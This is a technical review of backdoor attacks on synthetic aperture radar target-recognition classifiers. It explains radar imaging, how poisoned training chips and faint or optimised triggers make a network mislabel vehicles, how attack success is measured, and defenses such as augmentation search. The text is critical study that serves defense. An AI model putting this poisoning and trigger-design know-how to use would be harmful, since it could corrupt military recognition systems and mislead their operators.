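# Backdoor attacks on synthetic aperture radar target recognition models

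## How radar images are made and classified, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor attack corrupts an image classifier during training so that it behaves normally on ordinary images but gives an answer chosen by the attacker whenever an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), usually carried on an aircraft or satellite, combines the echoes it collects along its path into a high-resolution image. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it useful for finding vehicles and ships. In automatic target recognition (ATR), a computer identifies the type of vehicle or ship in such an image. A backdoored SAR classifier might identify a tank correctly in every test its owner runs, but label the same tank a truck when the trigger is in the image.

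Few people have studied backdoor attacks on SAR classifiers. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, reviewed the security of models that interpret images of the Earth and judged backdoor research to be in its infancy. The image attacks they described used optical pictures (one team pasted a white square into satellite photographs), and they listed triggers made of real objects as an open question. A 2024 lecture by Majumder, *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*, covers attacks on trained radar classifiers and defenses against those attacks, but not backdoors. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *DACO-BD*, presented what they called the first backdoor defense for SAR classifiers. In July 2026, members of that group wrote in *CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that no research on backdoor attacks against such classifiers existed. That overstates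 it, because their own earlier defense had already been tested against five types of backdoor attack on SAR data.

### From echoes to an image

A radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. The delay gives the range, which is the distance to whatever reflected the pulse. Two objects show up separately only if their ranges differ by at least about c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in the pulse. *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (Goodwin, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes simulations at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with a bandwidth of 0.5 GHz, which separates objects about 30 centimeters apart along the line of sight.

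The other direction, at right angles to the line of sight, is called cross-range. An ordinary antenna resolves it poorly because the beam spreads by an angle of about λ/D, the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. The simulated radar worked at 24 GHz, a wavelength of 1.25 centimeters. With an antenna one meter wide, everything within a strip about 60 meters across would blur together at a distance of five kilometers. A SAR avoids this by recording echoes from many positions as it moves and processing them as if they came from a single antenna as long as its path. For a path of length a and a distance L, *Tunable high-resolution synthetic aperture radar imaging* (2022) gives a cross-range resolution on the order of λL/a. *An Overview of Advances in Signal Processing Techniques* (2022) shows that the synthetic antenna's resolution is twice as fine as that of a physical antenna of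 the same length. With that factor included, about 100 meters of flight would reduce the 60-meter blur to 30 centimeters.

What makes the combination possible is phase, the position of the returning wave within its cycle. Goodwin and colleagues write the echo at frequency f, received from position p on the flight path, as

E(f, p) = E_T(f) · exp(−i4πf R_p / c)

where E_T is the target's own response and R_p is its distance from the radar at that position. Because the wave travels out and back, the phase goes through a full cycle every time the distance changes by half a wavelength, here about six millimeters. So the phase records distance very finely, and the computer can exploit this.

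*Indoor Synthetic Aperture Radar Measurements of Point-Like Targets* (2024) describes the usual processing in two steps. First, a Fourier transform turns each pulse's frequency samples into a profile of echo strength against distance. Then, for each point on a grid laid over the scene, the algorithm calculates the point's distance from each antenna position, undoes the phase rotation that this distance would have caused, and adds up the results. If there is a reflector at the point, its echoes add in phase and the sum is large, while echoes from elsewhere have mismatched phases and largely cancel.

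Each pixel of the result is a complex number, with a magnitude (how strong the echo was) and a phase. Classifiers mostly receive the magnitude alone, on a logarithmic scale. Goodwin and colleagues computed it as

x = (20 log₁₀|x_c| − μ) / D

with x_c the complex pixel and with μ and D chosen so that most values fall between −1 and 1. The logarithm is there because SAR pixel values typically span four or five powers of ten, as Kreucher notes in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*. Throwing away the phase looks wasteful, though Kreucher cites earlier work on the same data in which networks that used the complex values did not do significantly better. The input to the classifier is then a chip, a small image cut out around one target. Kreucher's chips measured 128 by 128 pixels.

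An attacker can interfere with this process at two points, by changing the scene or by editing the finished chip. An object placed beside a tank alters the echoes, and the processing described above then acts on that alteration. The alteration blurs, interferes with the tank's own echoes, and changes with the position of the aircraft. Someone who edits the finished chip skips all of this and can draw patterns that no arrangement of objects would send back to a radar. For this reason, Goodwin and colleagues perturbed the received signal before image formation, rather than the pixels, when they tested how easily their classifier could be fooled. The difference between changing the scene and editing the chip causes most of the difficulty in interpreting SAR backdoor experiments.

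### What a chip looks like

A person used to photographs would probably not recognize a tank in a SAR chip, because the chip shows a handful of bright spots and short lines instead of an outline and surfaces. These marks come from scattering centers, which are localized parts of the vehicle, such as edges, plates and inside corners, that return energy toward the radar. Goodwin and colleagues could simulate an entire object by summing the echoes from a few scattering centers. The attributed scattering center model (ASCM) is a formula that gives each center's echo from its position, strength, length, orientation and geometric type. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) uses such centers as a concise physical description of a target, which a person can check against what a network has learned.

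Much of the rest of the vehicle may hardly appear, because smooth metal reflects radar the way a mirror reflects light, and a mirror tilted away from the viewer looks dark. The pattern of bright spots therefore changes with the direction of view. As a result, Kreucher points out, rotating a SAR chip to make an extra training example, as can be done with a photograph, produces an image that no longer matches the direction from which the radar lit the scene.

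The target casts a dark shadow on the side away from the radar, where the beam did not reach the ground. The shadow's shape gives information about the vehicle's height and profile. The ground around the target and its shadow has a grainy texture called speckle, which comes from interference among the many small echoes within one image cell. Unlike the noise in most photographs, speckle multiplies the brightness instead of adding to it. A corner reflector, made of metal plates joined at right angles, appears as a compact point much brighter than its size would suggest, which is probably why researchers thought of using it as a trigger.

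### The recognition pipeline

An automatic target recognition (ATR) system starts with a radar image of a large scene. A detector searches the image for patches that stand out from their surroundings and cuts out a small image, called a chip, around each one. The system then rescales the chip's pixel values, and a classifier assigns the chip to a class. Most of this research uses MSTAR, a public US collection of vehicle images from the 1990s. Studies that use MSTAR leave out the detector because they start from chips that are already cut and centered.

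The classifier is nearly always a deep neural network, which *SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes as the established approach to interpreting high-resolution SAR images. It is usually a convolutional network, whose early layers slide small arrays of weights across the chip. Each array responds strongly wherever the pixels match the pattern it encodes, such as a bright spot next to a dark one. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the final layers turn them into one score per class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives low probability to the correct label. This procedure doesn't restrict the network to using the vehicle's pixels, and heat maps in *SRAW-Attack* show a SAR classifier relying more on the background than on the target.

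Some of these networks, such as A-ConvNets, were designed for radar, and others, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were designed for photographs. Kreucher compared more than thirty of them on ten vehicle classes, training each configuration 100 times on 806 simulated chips and testing it on 539 measured ones. The radar designs generally did best, but the photographic ones came fairly close if the pixel values were first preprocessed in a way suited to radar. The most effective preprocessing kept only the 400 brightest pixels of a chip, sorted them into six brightness levels and set the rest to zero.

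That step could matter for backdoors because it discards more than 97% of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 by 128 chip. A trigger made of faint changes to dark background pixels would mostly disappear before it reached the network, while one made of a few bright points would get through. Kreucher also shifted training chips at random by up to a tenth of their width, added artificial clutter and swapped some bright pixels with their neighbors, all of which would disturb a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions. None of these runs included a trigger, so these effects are inferred, but results obtained with chips that were only scaled may not carry over to a pipeline like Kreucher's.

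### A backdoor in formal terms

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea of a backdoor in *BadNets*, using handwritten digits and road signs. Later authors use much the same formal description for all kinds of images.

Take a training set D of pairs (x, y), where x is a chip and y its true class, and a network f with weights θ. The attacker picks a target label t and a trigger function G, which takes a chip and returns the same chip with the trigger in it. The attacker also picks a subset P of the training set to alter. Training on the result amounts to finding the weights that minimize

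Σ ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) + λ Σ ℓ( f(G(x); θ), t )

where the left-hand sum runs over the untouched examples and the right-hand sum over the chips in P. The function ℓ is the loss for one example. The clean term is ordinary training. The triggered term is small only if the network answers t when the trigger is present, whatever vehicle the chip shows.

The number λ sets the weight of the triggered term, and who controls it depends on the attack. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, omit λ, which is the same as setting it to one. Their attacker supplies data to a victim who trains normally, and can add weight to the triggered term only by altering more examples. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, include an explicit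 λ in the loss for SAR, and their attackers carry out part of the training themselves.

One set of weights can keep both terms of the loss low because a modern network has far more weights than it needs to tell ten vehicles apart, which leaves room for an additional rule. That rule is also easy to learn. The altered chips show different vehicles from different directions, and the trigger is the only thing they share that predicts the label t, so the network reaches a low loss by letting the trigger override everything else. Almost no ordinary chip contains the trigger, so the extra rule barely raises the clean term. This also makes the backdoor hard to notice, because an owner who checks the model on ordinary test images measures only the clean term.

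In changed-label poisoning, the kind described so far, the attacker inserts the trigger into chips of other classes and relabels them as t. Someone who checks the training set carefully may find a tank labelled as a truck, and Guo and colleagues expect such attacks to fail against anyone who inspects the data. Inspecting SAR chips would take an expert or a second classifier. In unchanged-label poisoning, the attacker inserts the trigger only into chips that already belong to class t, so every label is correct.

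A network learns the trigger less well when the altered images keep their correct labels. A chip of a truck, correctly labeled as a truck, already contains everything the network needs to classify it, so training does little to make the network rely on the trigger. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, tested this kind of attack on road signs, with a faint wave pattern as the trigger. In one experiment they planted two backdoors at once by altering a fifth of the images in each of two target classes. Averaged over their seven best results, the triggers worked 80% and 56% of the time, and even that required making the pattern twice as strong at test time as in training. At three times the strength, the figures rose to 90% and 67%. Guo and colleagues describe a changed-label attack on face recognition that worked more than 90% of the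 time after altering about one training image in ten thousand. The images and triggers differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is in the expected direction.

### Backdoors and evasion

Much of the research on attacking SAR classifiers concerns evasion rather than backdoors. In an evasion attack, the attacker takes a network that was trained without tampering and looks for a small change r to the input such that f(x + r) differs from f(x). The altered input is called an adversarial example. It exploits a weakness that training left by accident, whereas a backdoor is put there deliberately. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) is an evasion study that could be mistaken for a backdoor study, because the adversary tries to protect a vehicle on the ground by placing a few reflecting objects near it so that the classifier mislabels it.

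Xu and colleagues tabulate the differences between evasion attacks and backdoors. Evasion happens when the model is in use, with patterns computed separately for different images, and these patterns often fool other models too. A backdoor enters during training and uses a fixed pattern, chosen by the attacker, that does not work on models without the backdoor. These differences hold as a rule of thumb, but some evasion attacks use one perturbation for every image, and *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes backdoors whose trigger varies from image to image. Only the corrupted training reliably distinguishes a backdoor from an evasion attack.

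Suppose that a trigger consists of several bright artificial points and that a poisoned network misclassifies 95% of the chips containing it. Some of those errors might have occurred without the poisoning, since bright points in odd places could also confuse a network trained on unaltered data. Measuring how much of the 95% is due to the poisoning therefore requires testing such a network on the same triggered chips.

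### Measuring a backdoor

Nearly every study describes an attack with three numbers: the poisoning rate, the clean accuracy and the attack success rate. In a made-up example, a classifier distinguishes ten types of vehicle, with 300 training chips and 200 test chips of each type, or 3,000 and 2,000 in all. The attacker wants the classifier to label any vehicle as a truck when the trigger is present, so he takes 150 training chips from the other nine classes, inserts the trigger and relabels them as trucks.

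| Quantity | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 150 of 3,000 training chips altered | 5% |
| Clean accuracy of the backdoored network | 1,940 of 2,000 ordinary test chips correct | 97% |
| Clean accuracy of an honestly trained network | 1,950 of 2,000 ordinary test chips correct | 97.5% |
| Attack success rate | 1,710 of 1,800 triggered test chips labeled "truck" | 95% |
| The same triggered chips, honestly trained network | 90 of 1,800 labeled "truck" | 5% |

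The attack works, and the owner sees accuracy fall by half a percentage point, which an unlucky training run could also cause. The last row shows that the trigger alone makes an unpoisoned network classify 5% of the chips as trucks, so the poisoning accounts for the other 90 percentage points.

The attack success rate has a denominator of 1,800 because the trucks are left out. Guo and colleagues define it this way, which makes sense because a truck classified as a truck is not a success for the attacker. If a study includes the target class, a trigger with no effect still scores about 10% on a ten-class problem. Xu and colleagues' definition is looser in another way, since it counts every misclassified triggered image, including a tank classified as a vehicle other than a truck. Published rates are comparable only if the studies used the same definition.

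An overall poisoning rate of 5% can also mean a much higher rate within one class. After the attack, 450 training chips are labeled "truck", and 150 of those labels, a third, are false. Guo and colleagues therefore define a separate poisoning rate for each class, which is worth calculating whenever a study gives only the overall rate.

### What the attacker needs access to

Li and colleagues describe three situations in which an outsider can plant a backdoor. From the first to the third, the attacker gains power and the defender loses it. Training shared among several organizations is a fourth situation.

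- The attacker supplies training data, for instance by publishing a dataset that others download. The victim chooses the network, trains it and can inspect or clean every chip beforehand.
- The victim hands over the training to an outside company or cloud platform. The attacker can now alter both the data and the way the training runs, but has to return the type of network that the victim ordered. The victim can still test it and retrain it on a small set of trusted images.
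- The victim takes a finished model from somebody else. The attacker controlled everything about it, and if the supplier only answers queries over a network connection, the victim cannot even look at the weights.
- The attacker is a partner in joint training. In federated learning, several organizations each train on their own images and send only the resulting changes in the weights to a central server, which merges them. Hou and colleagues assume that a malicious partner has full control of its own data, labels and training but cannot see anyone else's. The server, for its part, cannot see the partners' images.

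Goodwin and colleagues observe that an adversary may control what a military radar records. This possibility is much less natural for photographs from the internet. In their example, missile defense, the other side decides what to show while the defender is gathering data. An adversary could fit real vehicles with extra reflectors whenever a foreign radar was likely to be imaging them, and so put a trigger into someone else's training set, with correct labels, without breaking into any computers. Goodwin and colleagues mention the risk of poisoned data but do not test it, and the adversary would have to guess which images ended up in training.

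After planting the backdoor, the attacker must also get the trigger to the classifier when it is in use. If the trigger exists only as pixel values, the attacker needs access to the victim's computers between image formation and classification. But someone who can alter images at that point could paste in a picture of a different vehicle, and would hardly need a backdoor. The threat is more distinctive if the trigger can be an object on the ground, because the attacker then needs no access to the victim's systems while the classifier is in use. Guo and colleagues therefore list robustness as a separate requirement for physical triggers, which must still work after a sensor has recorded them from another viewpoint or distance.

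## Pixel triggers found by evolutionary search, and a defense from the same group

### Backdoors in aerial and satellite photographs

The first backdoor experiments on images of the Earth used ordinary color photographs. In 2022 Brewer, Lin and Runfola pasted a white square, 25 pixels wide, into aerial and satellite photographs. They gave the altered photographs false labels and mixed them into the training data of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. Xu and colleagues report that the attack worked on both datasets tested, one of roads of varying quality and the other, UC Merced, of different kinds of land use. The square covers about 1% of a UC Merced image, so anyone who looked through the training set would spot it. The attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending heavily on the classes involved.

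Brewer's team also tried to find the poisoned images with activation clustering. For every training image, the defender records the outputs of one of the network's last layers, compresses them to three numbers and splits each class into two groups of similar images. Poisoned images should form their own group, because the network labels them by the square rather than the scenery. But the defenses the team tested were mostly ineffective on satellite images.

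Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, set out to make the trigger harder to see. A wavelet transform separates an image into a coarse, blurred version and several layers of fine detail. The attack mixes the coarse version of a trigger image, x̃, into the coarse version of the photograph, x:

x′_coarse = (1 − α) · x_coarse + α · x̃_coarse

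and then puts the photograph's own detail back. The trigger image was either an average of ten photographs from different classes or a patchwork of strips cut from them. With α at 0.4 and 30% of the training images altered, the attack gave these results on ResNet-18, a common network for photographs. AID is a larger set of images from Google Earth.

| Attack | UC Merced: clean accuracy | UC Merced: attack success | AID: clean accuracy | AID: attack success |
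|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | – | 94.7% | – |
| BadNets (white diagonal pattern) | 86.7% | 42.4% | 93.4% | 92.5% |
| White square | 83.7% | 45.1% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 82.7% | 21.3% | 76.8% | 23.9% |
| Wavelet, averaged trigger | 92.2% | 73.3% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Wavelet, strip trigger | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

The white square succeeded about twice as often on AID as on UC Merced. The datasets differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that AID had 5,000 training images and UC Merced only 1,050, so poisoning 30% of them altered 1,500 images in AID and 315 in UC Merced. The same trigger can therefore look weak or strong depending on the dataset, even at the same poisoning rate.

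WaNet was less effective than its figures suggest, because Dräger and colleagues counted any misclassified image as a success, including images that the network would have got wrong without the trigger. On AID, the network attacked with WaNet misclassified 23.2% of ordinary images and 23.9% of triggered ones, so the trigger had almost no effect.

They also mixed the averaged trigger directly into the pixels, without wavelets. Its success rate on UC Merced rose from 21% at α = 0.1 to 71% at α = 0.4, close to the 73% of the wavelet version. The wavelets therefore hardly made the attack more effective, but the team judged by eye that they left the images less blurred. A stronger trigger works more often but is easier to see. Later work on photographs continued to look for better ways to hide triggers. For example, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth Backdoor Attack for Remote Sensing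 Image Classification*, blended them into the natural background of the scene.

### Searching for a trigger

In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng and colleagues treat this trade-off as an optimization problem for SAR images and use a genetic algorithm to design the trigger. The algorithm starts with a population of candidate triggers, each a random set of pixels with noise drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Over many generations, it combines and alters the candidates at random and keeps the better ones.

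The search has two objectives. It tries to maximize the attack success rate and to minimize the L2 distance between a chip with the trigger and the same chip without it. A constraint limits how much worse the backdoored network may perform than an honestly trained one. In symbols, with G again the function that inserts the trigger into a chip x:

minimize 1 − ASR(G) and ‖G(x) − x‖₂, subject to error(backdoored) − error(clean) ≤ ε

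where ASR is the attack success rate and ε is the largest loss of accuracy the attacker will accept.

With two objectives, there is usually no single best trigger, so the algorithm compares candidates by Pareto dominance. One trigger dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | L2 distance | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
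| A | 97% | 4.0 | 0.5 points |
| B | 91% | 1.5 | 0.8 points |
| C | 88% | 2.0 | 0.3 points |

Suppose the attacker accepts an accuracy loss of up to one point. Trigger B dominates C because it works more often and changes the chip less. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A works more often but B is fainter. The search therefore favors A and B over C. C reduces accuracy the least, but this doesn't affect its ranking because the search treats accuracy loss only as a limit. If the attacker lowered the limit to 0.6 points, B would exceed it, and C would be worth keeping as a fainter alternative to A.

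*CMo-IABA* searches for triggers with a version of NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Deb and colleagues published in 2002. NSGA-II sorts the candidate triggers into layers. The top layer holds the candidates that no other candidate dominates, the next holds those dominated only by candidates in the top layer, and so on. Candidates in higher layers survive first. Within a layer, the algorithm gives priority to candidates that differ from their neighbors, so that the survivors cover the whole range from faint to strong. Crossover then builds new triggers from parts of two existing ones, and mutation makes small random changes. In the standard version, a candidate that satisfies the constraint beats any candidate that violates it. The search produces a set of triggers, and the attacker still has to pick one.

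To evaluate one candidate trigger, the attacker has to insert it into training chips, train a network on them and test the result. A population of 50 triggers over 100 generations would take 5,000 rounds of training, unless the attacker had a faster way to estimate success. That is a lot of computation, but not an unrealistic amount, because SAR chips and the networks trained on them are small.

A Chinese-language patent by Li, Weng and colleagues, *Backdoor attack design and evaluation system and method*, describes a similar procedure. The inventors normalize images from a SAR archive, train a clean model and search offline for the best trigger. They then insert the trigger into the clean images, train the clean model on the result and measure accuracy, concealment and attack success. The seven people named on the patent include all four people who wrote *CMo-IABA*. The patent's library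 catalog record lists no date or applicant.

During the search, the attacker needs correctly labeled SAR chips and a network to experiment on. An attacker who trains models for others has both, but one who only publishes a poisoned dataset would have to run the search on their own network. The resulting trigger may well be as effective in the victim's network, because that network also learns from the poisoned chips, but it could be less effective because it was tuned to a different network.

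Zeng and colleagues tested their attack on six types of network, using the MSTAR vehicle images and FUSAR-Ship, a collection of ship images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3. They report that it outperformed five other backdoor attacks in success rate and L2 distance. The abstract doesn't name the networks or the other attacks, and it gives no poisoning rate or figures for either measure. The reference list includes BadNets, WaNet and the faint wave pattern of Barni and colleagues, which are plausible candidates for the comparison. The patent's abstract describes the success rate only as extremely high.

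Even with the numbers, the comparison of L2 distances would be lopsided, because the search minimizes L2 distance, while whoever designed the white square made no effort to reduce it. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a white square of 5 by 5 pixels on a black background has an L2 distance of 5, and the search ought to find a trigger with a smaller one. The success rates are more interesting, because the search had to make the attack succeed while keeping the trigger faint.

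The selected triggers' scores may also be inflated. If the algorithm tries thousands of triggers and keeps those that score best on a set of chips, part of their score is luck, and they will probably do somewhat worse on new chips. A fair test needs chips that the search didn't use. The abstract doesn't specify which chips were used for the search and which for the final measurement.

### What L2 distance measures

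The L2 distance between two chips is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels:

‖G(x) − x‖₂ = √( Σ (G(x)_i − x_i)² )

where i runs over all the pixels. Researchers use it as a measure of invisibility because it is easy to compute and because a distance of zero means that nothing has changed. Above zero, the connection with what a person sees is loose. Take a chip of 128 by 128 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Adding 0.01 to every pixel gives an L2 distance of 1.28, and nobody would notice. Adding 0.4 to just ten pixels gives 1.26, practically the same, but now the chip has ten extra bright specks.

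The specks could pass for speckle on grainy ground, and Hou and colleagues warn that attackers can use speckle to conceal a trigger. In the target's dark shadow, which should return almost no echo, the same specks would look odd to a radar analyst. L2 distance is the same in both cases because it ignores pixel position.

The L2 distance is also a poor measure of the radar energy a trigger would need. Most classifiers receive chips on a logarithmic scale. If the range from 0 to 1 covers 50 decibels, adding 0.1 to a pixel multiplies its power by about three. This takes a tiny amount of energy for a pixel in shadow and a thousand times as much for a pixel 30 decibels brighter, though both changes add equally to the L2 distance.

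In *LADDER*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a similar evolutionary search with several objectives outside SAR. They argue that a trigger designed in a single domain can leave traces that are visible or that appear in the image's spectrum (its mix of coarse and fine patterns), so they optimize the trigger in two domains at once. The objection also applies to *CMo-IABA*, because a trigger made of scattered, independent pixel changes can have a small L2 distance and still add fine-grained variation that real radar images lack. A defender might detect such a trigger by examining each chip's spectrum, even if the trigger is too faint to see.

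### A defense built from altered training images

Two years before the attack appeared, largely the same team published a defense, *DACO-BD* (Zeng and colleagues). It relies on data augmentation, the common practice of training a network on altered copies of its images, such as shifted, flipped, blurred or noisy versions. Augmentation normally makes a network more accurate on new images, but it can also disrupt a backdoor. If the trigger consists of small changes to particular pixels, blurring the chip may erase them before the network learns to associate them with the attacker's label.

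Other triggers may still work after the same treatment, or even work better. A network trained on images with a white square shifted to many different places can learn to recognize the square anywhere. The best combination of augmentations is therefore hard to guess, so *DACO-BD* uses a genetic algorithm to find it. Each candidate is a list of augmentations of variable length, so the search covers both which augmentations to use and how many. Crossover and mutation produce new lists, much as they produce new triggers in *CMo-IABA*.

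The defense combines its two aims in a single score, which the algorithm minimizes:

F = w₁ · (change in test error) + w₂ · (attack success rate)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much lost accuracy counts relative to a working backdoor. For example, one list of augmentations might lower accuracy by 4 points and cut the attack success rate to 5%, while another lowers accuracy by 1 point and cuts the success rate to 15%. With equal weights of 0.5, the scores are 4.5 and 8, so the more aggressive list is chosen for its lower score. With 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on the attack, the scores are 4.2 and 3.8, so the gentler list is chosen. A search based on Pareto dominance would have kept both lists and left the choice to the user.

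Zeng and colleagues tested the defense against five types of backdoor attack on three datasets. They found that it weakened the attacks satisfactorily with a small loss of accuracy, and that it did better than four existing defenses and a classifier developed for hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. The abstract doesn't name the five attacks and, like the abstract of *CMo-IABA*, contains no success rates.

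The larger difficulty is that the score depends on the attack success rate, which can only be calculated using images that contain the trigger, and a real defender doesn't know the trigger. To get around this, Li, Weng and colleagues first create a poisoned SAR dataset with several known attacks and then search for the augmentations that work best on it, as described in their patent on the defense, *Data enhancement system and method for SAR image DNN classification model*. A defender could do the same with attacks from the literature and hope that the resulting augmentations also stop an unfamiliar attack.

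The natural way to test that hope would be to choose the augmentations using four attacks and measure their effect on the fifth. If the search and the test used the same five attacks, the results only show how well the augmentations work against attacks the defender already has, which is a much easier problem. The abstract doesn't specify whether the test included an attack left out of the search.

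*CMo-IABA* would have been a good test of *DACO-BD*, because it is a newer attack whose triggers came from an optimizer. But its reference list doesn't include *DACO-BD*, so the group probably didn't test the attack against its own defense. The list does include two well-known defenses for photographs, STRIP and fine-pruning. STRIP overlays other images on a suspicious input and checks whether the network's answer stays the same, as it would if a strong trigger were overriding everything else. A faint trigger could get lost under the overlay and escape detection. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean images and then retrains the network. The abstract of *CMo-IABA* reports no results against either defense.

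*DACO-BD* uses three datasets, FUSAR-Ship, MSTAR and UC Merced. UC Merced is the collection of color photographs that Brewer's team had used, although the abstract describes all three as SAR image classification datasets. According to Dräger and colleagues, it consists of 2,100 visible-light aerial images from the US Geological Survey, in 21 classes such as golf course, tennis courts and mobile home park. These images lack the speckle, scattering centers and radar shadows found in SAR images.

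Because of this mislabeling, results on UC Merced are not evidence about radar, and any average over the three datasets mixes radar results with results on aerial photographs. The tests on the other two datasets are unaffected. The same search over augmentations runs on aerial photographs without modification, which suggests that little of the method depends on radar. But some augmentations that suit aerial photographs, including rotation, don't suit SAR chips, as Kreucher warned. A search that includes accuracy on real chips in its score may avoid such augmentations if accuracy has enough weight.

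### Whether a pixel pattern has a radar counterpart

*CMo-IABA* builds its trigger in the finished image chip, and there are good physical reasons to doubt that objects on the ground could produce such a noise-like pattern.

The echo from even a very small reflector spreads over at least one resolution cell, the smallest area the radar can separate, with weaker ripples around it. Pixels in SAR images are usually somewhat smaller than a resolution cell, so neighboring pixels brighten together. If the search draws a separate random value for each pixel it changes, one pixel can brighten sharply while the next stays the same. No passive object would produce that pattern, because the radar cannot record variation on so fine a scale.

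Darkening a pixel is harder still, and Gaussian noise centered on zero darkens about half of the pixels it touches. An object placed in the scene adds an echo, which can brighten or darken the pixel depending on its phase relative to the existing echo. If the new echo has half the amplitude of the existing one, the pixel gains 3.5 decibels when the two are in phase and loses 6 decibels when they are exactly out of phase. At 24 GHz, the frequency of the simulated radar that Goodwin and colleagues used, moving the object three millimeters closer to the radar is enough to switch between these cases. Someone could darken a patch of ground by covering it with absorbing material, but this would produce a smooth dark area rather than a scatter of individually chosen pixels.

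An attacker might still look for an arrangement of objects whose radar image approximates a given pixel pattern, and the network might respond to the approximation. But the search does nothing to make this likely. It favors triggers that are faint and effective, and the radar's blurring would destroy a faint pattern spread over unrelated pixels.

A search can instead vary the properties of an object. Cui did this for evasion attacks in *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition*. The method identifies the parts of the target that the classifier relies on, uses them to decide the position and size of added scatterers, and then adjusts the scatterers' electromagnetic properties, structure and texture. In a simulation, this reduced the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 14.4%. The experiment did not involve poisoned training or real radar, but each candidate in the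 search was a description of something that might be built.

The pixel trigger of *CMo-IABA* suits a different attacker, one who can edit chips both before training and when the classifier is in use, such as a dishonest supplier of satellite images. The supplier could also paste in a false ship or erase a real one, but a customer who compared the image with another source might notice. A faint trigger leaves the ship in place and changes only the label that the customer's software assigns to it.

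## Triggers computed from a model of radar scattering

To use an object on the ground as a trigger, an attacker needs a pattern that a radar could record. One way to get such a pattern is to calculate the echo of a simple metal shape and form an image from that echo, instead of choosing pixel values directly. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in SAR Target Recognition with ASCM-Based Physically Realizable Triggers* (IEEE Transactions on Radar Systems). The first author, F. Zeng, is not the Zeng who led the work on *CMo-IABA* and *DACO-BD*.

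According to the title, the attack is hard to notice, the triggers come from the attributed scattering center model (ASCM), and physical objects could produce them. Hou and colleagues cite the article when they describe the trigger in their own experiments on shared training, a bright scatterer of 3 by 3 pixels. The title and the citation do not establish what access the attacker needs, how many chips the attacker alters, which networks and datasets the team used, how often the trigger works, how much the attack lowers clean accuracy, or how well it withstands defenses. The trigger Hou and colleagues used is weak evidence on any of these points, because they may have changed the design.

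*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes the attributed scattering center model (ASCM) and a method for turning it into images. The paper presents an evasion attack, but an attacker can use the same formula to generate a backdoor trigger.

### The formula

Gerry, Potter and colleagues published the ASCM in 1999. It relies on the fact that when the wavelength is much shorter than the vehicle, the vehicle's echo is close to the sum of the echoes from separate scattering centers. For one center, Peng and colleagues give the echo at frequency f and viewing angle φ as

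E(f, φ) = A · (i f / f_c)^α · exp[−i (4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)] · sinc[(2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ̄)] · exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

where c is the speed of light, f_c the radar's center frequency and i the square root of −1. The angle φ covers only the few degrees through which the radar moves while it collects one image, and is zero in the middle of that path. The seven remaining symbols describe the scattering center:

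- A is the amplitude, which sets how bright the center appears.
- x and y give its position in meters, with x along the line of sight and y across it. The expression x cos φ + y sin φ is the extra distance from the radar to the center, compared with the middle of the scene. It affects only the phase, in the same way as the distance R_p in the echo of any other object.
- α is the frequency exponent. It determines whether the echo gets stronger or weaker as the frequency rises, and this depends on the object's shape.
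- L is the length of the center. A small corner has L = 0, while the edge of a truck bed might have a length of several meters.
- φ̄ is the orientation of a long center, the viewing angle at which it faces the radar squarely.
- γ describes how the echo of a small center changes with the viewing angle. Long centers have γ = 0, because L and φ̄ already account for the change.

The function sinc(u) is sin(u)/u. It equals 1 when u is zero and drops as u moves away from it, so a long center is brightest when φ equals φ̄. The echo fades faster for longer centers as φ moves away from φ̄. At 9.6 GHz, where the wavelength is about three centimeters, the echo of a one-meter edge disappears when the radar is 0.9 degrees off from facing it squarely.

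The exponent and the length together distinguish eight simple shapes. The table's last column shows the exponent's effect for a radar like the one that recorded MSTAR, with frequencies from about 9.3 to 9.9 GHz.

| α | Small center (L = 0) | Long center (L > 0) | Amplitude at the top of the band, compared with the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trihedral corner (three plates) | Dihedral corner (two plates) | 6% higher |
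| 0.5 | Top hat (upright cylinder on a flat base) | Cylinder | 3% higher |
| 0 | Sphere | Straight edge seen from the side | Equal |
| −0.5 | – | Diffraction from an edge | 3% lower |
| −1 | Diffraction from a corner tip | – | 6% lower |

Flat plates concentrate the returning energy into a narrower beam as the wavelength gets shorter, so corners made of plates have the highest exponent. A cylinder has a lower exponent because it is flat in only one direction, and a sphere's is lower still because it curves in every direction.

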